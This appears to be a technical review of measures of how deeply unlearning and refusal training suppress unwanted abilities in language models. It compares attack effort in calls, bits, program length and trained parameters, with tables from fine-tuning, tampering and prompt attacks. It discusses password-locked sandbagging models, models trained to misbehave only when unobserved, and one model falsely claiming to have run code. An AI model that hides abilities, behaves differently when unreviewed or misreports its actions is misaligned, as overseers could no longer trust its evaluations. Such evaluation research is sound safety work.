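Calls can also be used to compare models. The random-change attack used an average of 27.4 calls per request on Llama 3.1 8B and 64.2 on GPT-4o. The true gap is probably larger, because requests that never succeeded were counted as 100 calls, though they might have needed more. This happened with 45.5% of the requests to GPT-4o and 4% of those to Llama.

The number of calls is a suitable measure of effort for a model on a provider's servers. It is of little use for a downloaded model, because nobody limits how often its owner can run it, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning. For published weights, computation is a more useful measure than calls.

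Neither computation nor bits measures effort well when an attack is ready-made. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find effective text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then used that text against Qwen3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. It worked on 15% of requests and never reached the 50% threshold. Someone who copies such text from the internet needs computation only to generate the answer, so the measured depth can drop sharply as soon as anyone publishes a good attack, although the model hasn't changed. An evaluator can report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

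### Measuring what the model learned in bits

Computation measures how long the machines run, but the model may learn very little from a long run. Donoway and colleagues start from a method called prequential coding to measure what a model learns.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using a code based on the model's current probabilities, so each answer takes as many bits as the model's loss on it. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. Later answers take fewer bits as the model improves. At the end Bob has the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

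The number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses on the examples, each measured just before the model trained on it. Some of those bits would have been necessary even with the finished model, because nobody can predict every answer perfectly. Subtracting them gives the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL estimates how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

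Coin flips are a good check on EDL because each new flip takes one bit to encode both before and after training. EDL is therefore zero on average, however long the training lasts and however well the model memorizes the flips. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step makes the model worse on new examples. Overfitting can break this condition and make EDL negative.

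Now take two invented models that both start with a loss of 3.0 bits on an unwanted behavior and finish with a loss of 0.2. The first has losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 on four successive examples, so its EDL is

2.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.8 bits.

The loss of the second falls from 3.0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, which takes 29 examples. Its EDL is

2.8 + 2.7 + 2.6 + … + 0.1 + 0 = 40.6 bits.

A test before or after training would give the same result for both models, but the second had to learn more than ten times as much. If both then trained on another hundred examples at a loss of 0.2, the number of examples would rise by a hundred while the EDL stayed the same.

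The comparison works only because the final losses are equal. A model whose loss stays at 3.0 has an EDL of zero, because it has learned nothing. A low EDL is therefore evidence of shallow suppression only if the behavior came back. An evaluator would measure suppression depth as the lowest EDL among the fine-tuning runs that reach the restoration threshold.

### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to separate eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely ways to handle a question, each leading to a different answer. Showing it the right answer takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and identifies which way to use. If the model has no suitable way, the examples have to supply the whole method, which usually takes far more bits.

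The change in EDL per example as the training set grows also helps distinguish eliciting from teaching. In eliciting, it falls steadily because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it can rise at first because the model can't handle new questions reliably until it has seen every part of the skill. If a skill has 20 equally common parts, seeing them all takes about 72 randomly chosen examples on average.

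The paper previews experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a small model trained on simple stories. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that information by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL reflects what a model already knows, since the researchers had added the knowledge themselves.

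*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, appears to be the full version of those experiments. It covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level of performance, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of what a model could do. However, models either had or lacked these abilities; safety training had not suppressed them.

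Refusals could complicate the use of EDL for suppressed behavior because EDL, like the number of steps, mixes how strongly training suppressed the behavior with how much of it is missing. A compliant opening adds about 10 bits to the first training answer if the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and about 20 if the probability is one in a million. Donoway and colleagues recommend leaving out tokens that only format an answer. An evaluator could similarly count the bits for the opening and the content separately, which would help tell a strong refusal from lost knowledge.

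### The number of bits depends on the training

EDL depends on the training method and the data as well as the model. If the first invented model were trained at a lower learning rate, its losses might be 3.0, 2.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Its EDL would then be 7.0 bits instead of 3.8, with the same starting weights.

The batch size can matter even more. The count uses the model's loss on each answer before it trains on any answer in that batch. With batches of 16, the first model's opening batch would contribute 16 × 2.8 = 44.8 bits, which is more than the second model's total when it trains on one example at a time. Bit counts therefore need the same care over settings as step counts. The order of the data matters too, since seeing an informative example early reduces the bits that later ones add.

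Repeated passes over the data add nothing to the sum of losses, because Bob already has the answers and can repeat the training alone. Ten passes take ten times as much computation as one, but Alice sends the same number of bits. The effort of an attacker with few examples and a lot of computing power would therefore look small in bits but large in FLOPs.

The choice of test data matters when a behavior is rare. If training saves one bit on each prompt with a certain trigger, and 5% of prompts have that trigger, the average saving is 0.05 bits per prompt. An evaluator who tests on ordinary prompts could find almost no EDL even though the behavior has fully returned on prompts with the trigger.

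### The shortest program that restores the behavior

EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that also covers prompts and changes to the weights. The hypothesis in the title is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

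C(δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P with access to θ is at least δ },

where P is a program, θ the model's weights and δ the target score. The formula has the same form as the definition of suppression depth, with the program's length as the cost and δ as the restoration threshold.

No method can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers write Python programs and count their bits. The count includes the code and any prompt, training data or extra weights the program contains, but not the model or the standard software libraries. Like a successful attack, each program gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

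A program that fine-tunes the model has to contain the training data. To shorten the program, the researchers compress each batch with the model just before training on it, which is prequential coding again. The program has to include all the bits, even those that EDL subtracts, so the answers for the two invented models take 4.6 and 46.4 bits instead of 3.8 and 40.6. It also has to contain the questions, which Bob already had.

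The programs can be very short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality scale. The shortest useful programs mostly contained prompts, those of medium length contained training data, and the longest contained extra weights.

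The last few points require much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B solved 78.4% of the mathematics problems with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving until its programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. So adaptation often takes only kilobytes, but this depends on the target score. Suppression depth measured in bits would probably depend just as much on the restoration threshold.

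Further training by the developers made the programs much shorter. With the finished versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, programs of about 10,000 bits scored nearly as well as longer ones, partly because the developers had trained these versions on data for the same tasks. Safety training might instead lengthen the shortest program that produces an unwanted behavior, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest only that their measure could be used to estimate how much easier a published model makes an unsafe task.

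Measuring effort by program length could resolve a discrepancy in the biology experiments, where filtering looked deep against fine-tuning but shallow against prompts that contained the answer. Fine-tuning and prompting both have to supply the missing knowledge, and program length counts the bits this takes. A program that could answer every test question would need a passage for each, while one that only stops a model from refusing might need a single short instruction. By this measure, filtering should look deeper than refusal training even when the attacker may use prompts.

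The main weakness of measuring depth in bits is that a short program can start an enormous search. A few lines of code can make a computer keep changing a request at random until a judge accepts the answer. The program is the same length whether the search takes a second or a thousand years. A depth in bits therefore also needs a limit on computation.

### Counting trained parameters

It is easier to count how many parameters an attacker has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training only a small, randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

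Storing 100 parameters at 16 bits each takes at most 1,600 bits, plus the length of a short rule for choosing them. The parameters probably hold less information than that. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained from scratch. If that figure applied here, 100 parameters would hold about 360 bits. The file size of trained weights is therefore a loose upper limit on the information in them.

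*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea on suppressed behavior. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3 8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. In that case, one version left out warnings about obvious dangers, for example. Each version had a control that never misbehaved. Ten attacks, which either supplied the start of an answer or gave the model another character to play, elicited the behavior from the five models and their controls at indistinguishable rates.

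The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the behavior, without the special system prompt, training only a random fraction of the parameters. At 5%, all five models showed their hidden behavior more strongly than their controls did. With too few parameters, neither the model nor its control learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behavior easily. The useful range was mostly 3% to 10%, but it was 10% to 50% for the model that left tasks unfinished.

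They also tried the method on behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, although their ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. Fine-tuning with 5% of the trainable parameters brought the behavior to 64% of the level it reached with all of them. For two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. This comparison is weaker than one with a control model, because false claims about code may be easier to learn than angry outbursts.

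The fraction of parameters isn't yet a stable measure of depth. Kane and colleagues report that 15% to 25% of parameters were necessary in one experiment on Gemma 3 27B's tendency to sound distressed after several turns of conversation, and that 5% were enough in another experiment on the same tendency. They don't report how often the method would miss a hidden behavior or find one that isn't there.

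## Do the different measures agree?

The measures agree only in part. Models that are vulnerable to one kind of intervention are often vulnerable to others, so the measures probably have something in common. But the ranking of two unlearned models can reverse when the fine-tuning data change, and a little training can restore nearly all of the suppressed behavior in a model where every prompt failed to elicit it. If one measure shows that a behavior is deeply suppressed, that is therefore only weak evidence that the others will too.

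Two measures agreed on the dissociated models described earlier, since small pushes and short fine-tuning both exposed their weakness. But the models' builders had put that weakness there deliberately. Researchers have to try many interventions on many models to learn whether such agreement is common.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn biology knowledge relevant to weapons. They saved eight checkpoints from each method's training run and added one TAR model that other researchers had released, for 65 models in total. They tried 11 attacks on each model and recorded how much each attack raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test.

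Five of the attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, one perturbed the embeddings, one the activations of an early layer, and one pruned the least important weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on unrelated encyclopedia text and two on biology papers (one with LoRA, one updating all the weights). The researchers designed each attack to work on any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing the answer to a particular question.

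The table shows the best checkpoint from each method, judged by how much biology it had unlearned and how much general ability it had kept. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column gives a conversation score from 0 to 1. RMU + LAT adds training against perturbations to the activations, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations.

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
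|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The two kinds of attack agree at the extremes. The ELM model recovered the most under both, and no model recovered less than TAR under either. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is of little use. Between the extremes, the rankings differ. The best input attack raised RMU's accuracy by 8 points and RepNoise's by only 1, which makes RepNoise look more deeply suppressed. Tampering reversed the order, raising RMU's accuracy by 31 points and RepNoise's by 36.

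On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best input attack. The fine-tuning was also fast. Che and colleagues say these runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The shortest run, a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text is unlikely to have taught the models the answers.

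### What three components can show

To see how many separate weaknesses the attacks were exploiting, Che and colleagues put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the grid. With two scores per model, for example, the gain of model i under attack j is approximately

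gain(i, j) ≈ m(j) + s₁(i) × w₁(j) + s₂(i) × w₂(j),

where m(j) is the attack's average gain, s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores, and w₁ and w₂ describe how strongly the attack depends on each score. If resistance were a single property, one score per model would explain nearly all the variation. If the 11 attacks had nothing in common and varied equally, three scores would explain only about 3/11, or 27%. In the actual results, three explained 89%.

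Resistance in these models therefore seems to have fewer dimensions than there are attacks. It also seems to have more than one dimension, because the first component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

The 89% may overstate how much the attacks share. The researchers describe centering each column but not rescaling the columns to an equal spread, so attacks with large gains count for more. If two attacks had ten times the standard deviation of the other nine, their variances would be 100 times as large, and together they would make up 200/209, or 96%, of the total. Two components could explain that much even if the other nine attacks were unrelated. Fine-tuning produced much larger gains than input attacks, so the components may largely describe fine-tuning.

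Correlations between pairs of attacks don't have this problem, because they ignore scale. The input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so one input attack predicts 61% to 94% of the variation in another (the squared correlations). The tampering attacks correlated less, with one another and with the input attacks. LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than the input attacks were to the attacks that perturb activations. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning behaved much like the input attacks that don't use gradients.

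The way the researchers made the models may also explain some of the correlation. Early in an unlearning run, a model still answers nearly 70% of the questions correctly, so no attack can raise its accuracy by much. Late in the run, its accuracy is close to 25%, so every attack can raise it by more. The gains from all 11 attacks could therefore increase together during a run even if the attacks exploited different weaknesses. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to models that had unlearned more, and they note that the 65 data points are not independent. Because the 65 models came from eight unlearning methods, the effective sample size is, for many purposes, closer to eight than to 65.

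Two attacks can be perfectly correlated and still need different amounts of effort. If one attack raises the accuracy of three models by 10, 20 and 30 points and another raises it by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between their gains is 1. But if the behavior counts as restored after a gain of 15 points, the first attack restores it in two models and the second in none.

The attacks also had very different budgets. By the researchers' count, developing a GCG attack took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes, a push on the activations took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and fine-tuning took at most 16 of each. These counts are only a rough guide to computation, because the passes covered different amounts of text. The study compared how much each attack recovered with its own budget, not the smallest budget that reached a threshold, so it is still unclear whether depths measured in steps, push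 sizes and bits would share the same few components.

### Predicting an attack nobody has seen

If a few components govern resistance, how well known attacks work on a model should help predict how well new ones will. To test this, the UK AI Security Institute provided a private input attack that only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as this attack did on 60 of the 65 models, a slightly weaker result than before. The correlations were also weaker, but pruning and unrelated fine-tuning still predicted which models the private attack would work on.

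The prediction mostly failed when the questions changed. The institute also had its own test of dangerous biology, and the models' scores on it correlated with their WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. Che and colleagues found that, apart from pruning and unrelated fine-tuning, the tampering attacks explained little of the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio scores didn't. How well a model resists attacks on one set of questions may not show what it can do on another set, even in the same subject.

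The researchers also tested whether the results of a few attacks could predict the success of the best input attack. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, so the prediction could not rely on other checkpoints from the same method. With four attacks as predictors, the fit was 0.77 without tampering attacks and 0.83 with them, where 1 would be perfect. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average success of input attacks. Input attacks already predict one another well on average, so tampering seems to add information mainly about the worst case.

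The improvement might be larger for a new kind of attack. The study's two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, both use gradients to search for text, and their results correlated at 0.88. Someone who has tried one therefore already knows a lot about the other's results.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusals with nine released versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high percentage is less meaningful here because nine models allow at most eight components. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best input attack on every model except the one that already complied. There was no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

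The tampering attacks' success rates correlated with those of Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads its requests over several turns of conversation, but were not generally higher. A developer who treated the fine-tuning result as a cautious upper estimate could therefore have underestimated how often Cascade would succeed.

All these models come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the study can't show whether the same components would appear in another model family or in models pretrained on filtered data.

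### Related and unrelated training

Even when fine-tuning is the only measure, the ranking of two models can depend on the training data. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 methods for unlearning dangerous biology knowledge. They fine-tuned each unlearned model separately on 400 examples of the unlearned material and on 8,000 examples of an unrelated task (school mathematics, judging whether one sentence follows from another, or judging whether a review is positive). The 400 related examples generally restored more of the knowledge.

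In the main tests, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, NPO withstood related training better than RMU did, but unrelated training worse. The same reversal appeared on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, so a lower figure means stronger resistance.

| Qwen2.5 14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After related training | 69% | 79% |
| After school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
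| After sentence comparison | 70% | 35% |
| After review judging | 53% | 36% |

With a restoration threshold of 50%, every kind of unrelated training restores the knowledge in the NPO model, and none restores it in the RMU model. With a threshold of 75%, only the RMU model recovers the knowledge, and only after related training. Neither model's knowledge is more deeply suppressed in general.

The way the two methods suppress answers may explain the reversal. On Llama, NPO had pushed the scores of all four answer letters down to similar low values, while RMU had mostly changed their order. Fine-tuning on any task might reverse a general drop in the scores, but it has no obvious way to make the right answer score highest again. NPO had also done more damage to other abilities. On Qwen, the NPO model solved none of the school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, compared with 90% for the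 RMU model. The NPO model still correctly answered 72% of general knowledge questions in multiple-choice form, so this damage can't fully explain its low biology score.

Fan and colleagues also attacked the 12 Llama models with optimized prompts. Resistance to these prompts was more closely associated with resistance to related training than with resistance to unrelated training. They suggest this is because prompts and related training both target the worst case within the unlearned subject, while unrelated training changes the weights without targeting it. Most methods designed for robustness improved resistance to all three, so these kinds of resistance can be connected, but the researchers caution against treating robustness as a single property.

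The results also depend on what the model was trained to unlearn. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, can also bring knowledge back. On a benchmark about the contents of books, storing the NPO model's weights in 4 bits raised its score for remembering the unlearned books from 2.1 to 30.3. The RMU model's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. When NPO and RMU were used to make Llama unlearn dangerous biology, the same compression changed each model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

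### When prompts recover nothing

Two measures of suppression can disagree almost completely. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made the model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code by raising the loss on them in 100 successive rounds. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried five ways to restore it. Quantization recovered nothing. Putting five of the forgotten examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 0.01%, and rewording the input or adding a jailbreak raised it to 0.03%. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material raised it to 78.2%.

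A separate set of runs varied the source and amount of the fine-tuning data, with amounts given as shares of the forgotten set's size.

| Fine-tuning data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten material | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retained material | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

With a threshold of 50%, the depth is at most 10% of the forgotten set when the data come from that set, and more than 60% with either of the other sources. An evaluator who tried only prompts, or who stopped at 10% of the unrelated text, would have had a censored reading.

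The prompts probably failed because the model was broken, and fine-tuning succeeded partly because it repaired the model. Xu and colleagues call this kind of forgetting catastrophic, meaning that the model also loses what it should keep. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retained material from 65.5% to 6.2% and on school mathematics from 39.6% to zero. Fine-tuning then restored both almost fully. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge from a model that can hardly produce text, so these results don't show that the material was deeply hidden from prompts in a model that otherwise worked normally.

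One measurement of the activations did predict whether fine-tuning would restore the forgotten material. Xu and colleagues measured how far the model's average activations had drifted from the original model's along the two main directions of variation in each layer. They ran the 100 rounds of unlearning at three learning rates, and accuracy on the forgotten material ended below 17% each time. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about 80% at the two lower rates, where the drift had been about 10 and 12, but only 2% at the highest rate, where the drift had been 133.

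Drift predicts recovery only among versions of the same model. A version of Qwen3 14B with a drift of 40 recovered to 77%, while a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a drift of 34 stayed at 0.2%. Drift also doesn't distinguish deep suppression from general damage to the model, since the Yi model with a drift of 133 never regained its other abilities either.

Xu and colleagues found one case that looked both lasting and selective. Using a method that changes only the most influential weights, they cut accuracy on the forgotten material to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retained material raised it to just 46.9%. However, they did not fine-tune this model on the forgotten material. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of that material was enough to restore performance.

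Testing only fine-tuning can also be misleading. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against simple changes that involve no training, including some made at run time.

### When the instrument is too weak

Two measures can also seem to disagree because someone used one of them badly. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues tested models with a hidden ability, including password-locked models, which answer correctly only if the prompt contains a password. They reported that fine-tuning could bring out the ability but steering the activations could not, which suggested that the suppression was shallow when measured by fine-tuning but deep when measured by steering.

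Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the comparison with a better-chosen change to the activations. They used 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy each intervention recovered.

| Intervention | Lowest of 11 models | Highest of 11 models |
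|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Better-chosen activation edit | 94% | 101% |
| Simpler activation edit | 6% | 101% |
| Random activation edit | 0% | 1% |

All 11 models are about equally easy to unlock by either of the first two measures. An evaluator who had only the simpler edit would have concluded that they differ greatly. On Qwen2.5 32B, the simpler edit recovered 6% of the gap, while the better edit recovered 94%. On the three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the better edit recovered 99%, 94% and only 44% of the gap.

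Measures can also mislead when they agree. Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to a password-locked model. The ability was intact, because with the password the model was still within four percentage points of its original accuracy. Yet the activation edit, the random edit and fine-tuning each recovered 19% of the gap or less, which together would suggest deep suppression. Other training settings might have worked, since fine-tuning recovered 40 points from the circuit-broken model that Che and colleagues tested. Two failed attempts are independent evidence only if they would not fail for the same reason.

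Measures can also disagree because of how answers are scored. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the activation edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. When they used free-form answers and counted only coherent text, the figure was 35%. Fan and colleagues found a similar difference between scoring methods without an attack. On Llama, NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice scores, but the RMU model's written answers still contained the correct fact 16% of the time, compared with 2% for NPO and 70% for the original model.

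### Which measures to combine

Input attacks predict one another fairly well, so a first tampering attack usually adds more information than a sixth input attack. Che and colleagues searched for the sets of three attacks that best predicted the worst input attack, and each of the five best sets included at least one attack of each kind. Testing more types of harmful fine-tuning may also add little on average. In *TamperBench* (2026), six types each produced an average harmfulness score between 0.76 and 0.84 across 21 models, although averages can hide differences between models.

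A reasonable minimum would be fine-tuning on the unwanted behavior, fine-tuning on unrelated data, shifting the activations with a random shift as a control, and prompting repeatedly, sometimes with relevant information. Supplying information matters because the filtered models that resisted long fine-tuning could immediately answer from a passage in the prompt. Xu and colleagues recommend combining tests of behavior, limited relearning and measurements of the activations, since none of them alone can certify unlearning. The evaluator should also check general ability before and after each intervention.

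Reports should give the result of each measure separately, because an average over four measures would hide the one that brought back the unwanted behavior with little effort. That measure matters most to anyone who can use it. A developer who keeps the weights private may still reasonably care most about the results from prompts.

If an evaluator can use only one measure, fine-tuning on related data is probably the best choice. In the experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, it nearly always recovered at least as much of the suppressed behavior as prompts did, so a model that resists fine-tuning with well-chosen settings and still works normally will often resist prompts too. The filtered models are a clear exception. The safeguards that failed without any training are a weaker exception because, as Kuo and colleagues note, earlier work had already shown that small adjustments to the fine-tuning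 could defeat them.

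## Can one model's depth be compared with another's?

Evaluators can compare two versions of the same model fairly directly if they test both in the same way. Unrelated models are harder to compare, because a behavior may return sooner in one just because it learns everything faster. The most useful correction is to divide each model's count by the count for a matching control that never had the behavior, but few released models have such a control.

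### What differs besides depth

Computation grows with the number of parameters, so 50 training steps on the same text take about 16 times as much computation in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 500 million.

Models also split text into tokens differently. If one model's tokenizer turns a passage into 250 tokens and another's turns it into 200, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers 400 such passages for the first model and 500 for the second. If both models need 500 bits to encode the passage, they predict it equally well, but the loss per token is 2 bits for the first and 2.5 for the second. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch in loss by reporting it per passage or per character.

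Measuring pushes on the activations in relative terms removes most of the difference in scale between models. Differences in learning speed are harder to remove. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on how long relearning takes when the loss surface is shaped like an idealized bowl. The limit depends on the model's current loss on the forgotten data and on the ratio between the bowl's largest and smallest curvatures. A model can therefore relearn slowly because it is far from the right answers or because the shape of its loss surface slows training.

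A model's general ability affects any score that depends on answer quality, since a weak model may agree to a harmful request and then write something useless. The rate of the behavior before suppression also matters, because it limits how much there is to restore.

### When every model fails

*TamperBench*, the benchmark that automates the search over fine-tuning settings, applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defenses. Six of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless text, and one changed the embeddings.

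For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 settings, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and between 16 and 1,024 steps. They used a single setting for the embedding attack because each run took seven to eight times as much computation. They discarded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. They reported the highest harmfulness score among the remaining settings. This score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing its answers were.

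Every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were also vulnerable. In a smaller test with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

These scores are good evidence that none of the models withstands a determined attacker. But they are a poor basis for ranking the models, as are attack success rates close to 100%. Each worst-case score is the highest from up to 321 tries, which pushes nearly every model toward the top of the scale. A model that needs 1,024 steps to reach 0.88 gets the same score as one that needs 16, so a ranking also requires the number of steps each model needs to reach a fixed threshold.

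A weaker attack can reveal differences that a strong one hides. The researchers also tried fine-tuning for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With tuned settings, a defense called Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the Llama 3 8B base model. After the full-strength attack, every version of these models scored at least 0.82.

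The benchmark also compared base models with their post-trained versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and, in some cases, to refuse harmful requests. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious attacks, as scored by a small model trained to rate it.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
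| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training lowered the score in every Qwen3 model and raised it in every Llama 3 model. Scores from the benchmark's main judge moved in the same directions. The score mixes willingness with ability, so the increase in Llama doesn't show that post-training made suppression shallower. After the attacks, both versions of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained version scored higher because its answers were slightly more specific and convincing. In Qwen3 4B, the post-trained version scored lower both because it refused more often (15% versus 9%) and because its answers were less specific.

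Small models can also look resistant because they are less capable. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 with the main judge and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84, but they refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how well refusal holds up should therefore compare refusal rates and report answer quality separately.

### Damage that looks like resistance

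A defense can lower a model's harmfulness by making it less capable overall. In *TamperBench*, a TAR model released by its developers had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But even before any attack, it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from formatting, since 22% of its responses gave no answer letter, but a judge that graded the answers by meaning still marked only 24% correct.

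The 10% limit on lost ability may also favor a damaged model. With 560 test questions, the undefended model could lose about 25 correct answers before the researchers discarded an attack setting. The TAR model could lose only about 10, so random variation in the score could lead them to discard an effective setting.

Attacks can damage a model's capabilities too. Without the limit, the most harmful full fine-tuning run on Qwen3 8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but probably could not have helped much with them.

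Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for such damage in the weights. They compute the slope of the loss on a text with respect to each weight, and use the average squared slope to measure how sensitive the model's predictions on that text are to the weight. They then measure how much unlearning changed these sensitivities on three kinds of text: the unlearned subject, related material the model should keep, and general encyclopedia text. They call the unlearning globally destructive if the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three quarters as large as the bigger of the other two changes.

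They tested this on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They ran the same small relearning attack on each version, training it for five passes over 50 documents. The table shows accuracy for five of the versions. ATU and DPO are two other unlearning methods. The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on general knowledge, and guessing would score 25%.

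| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

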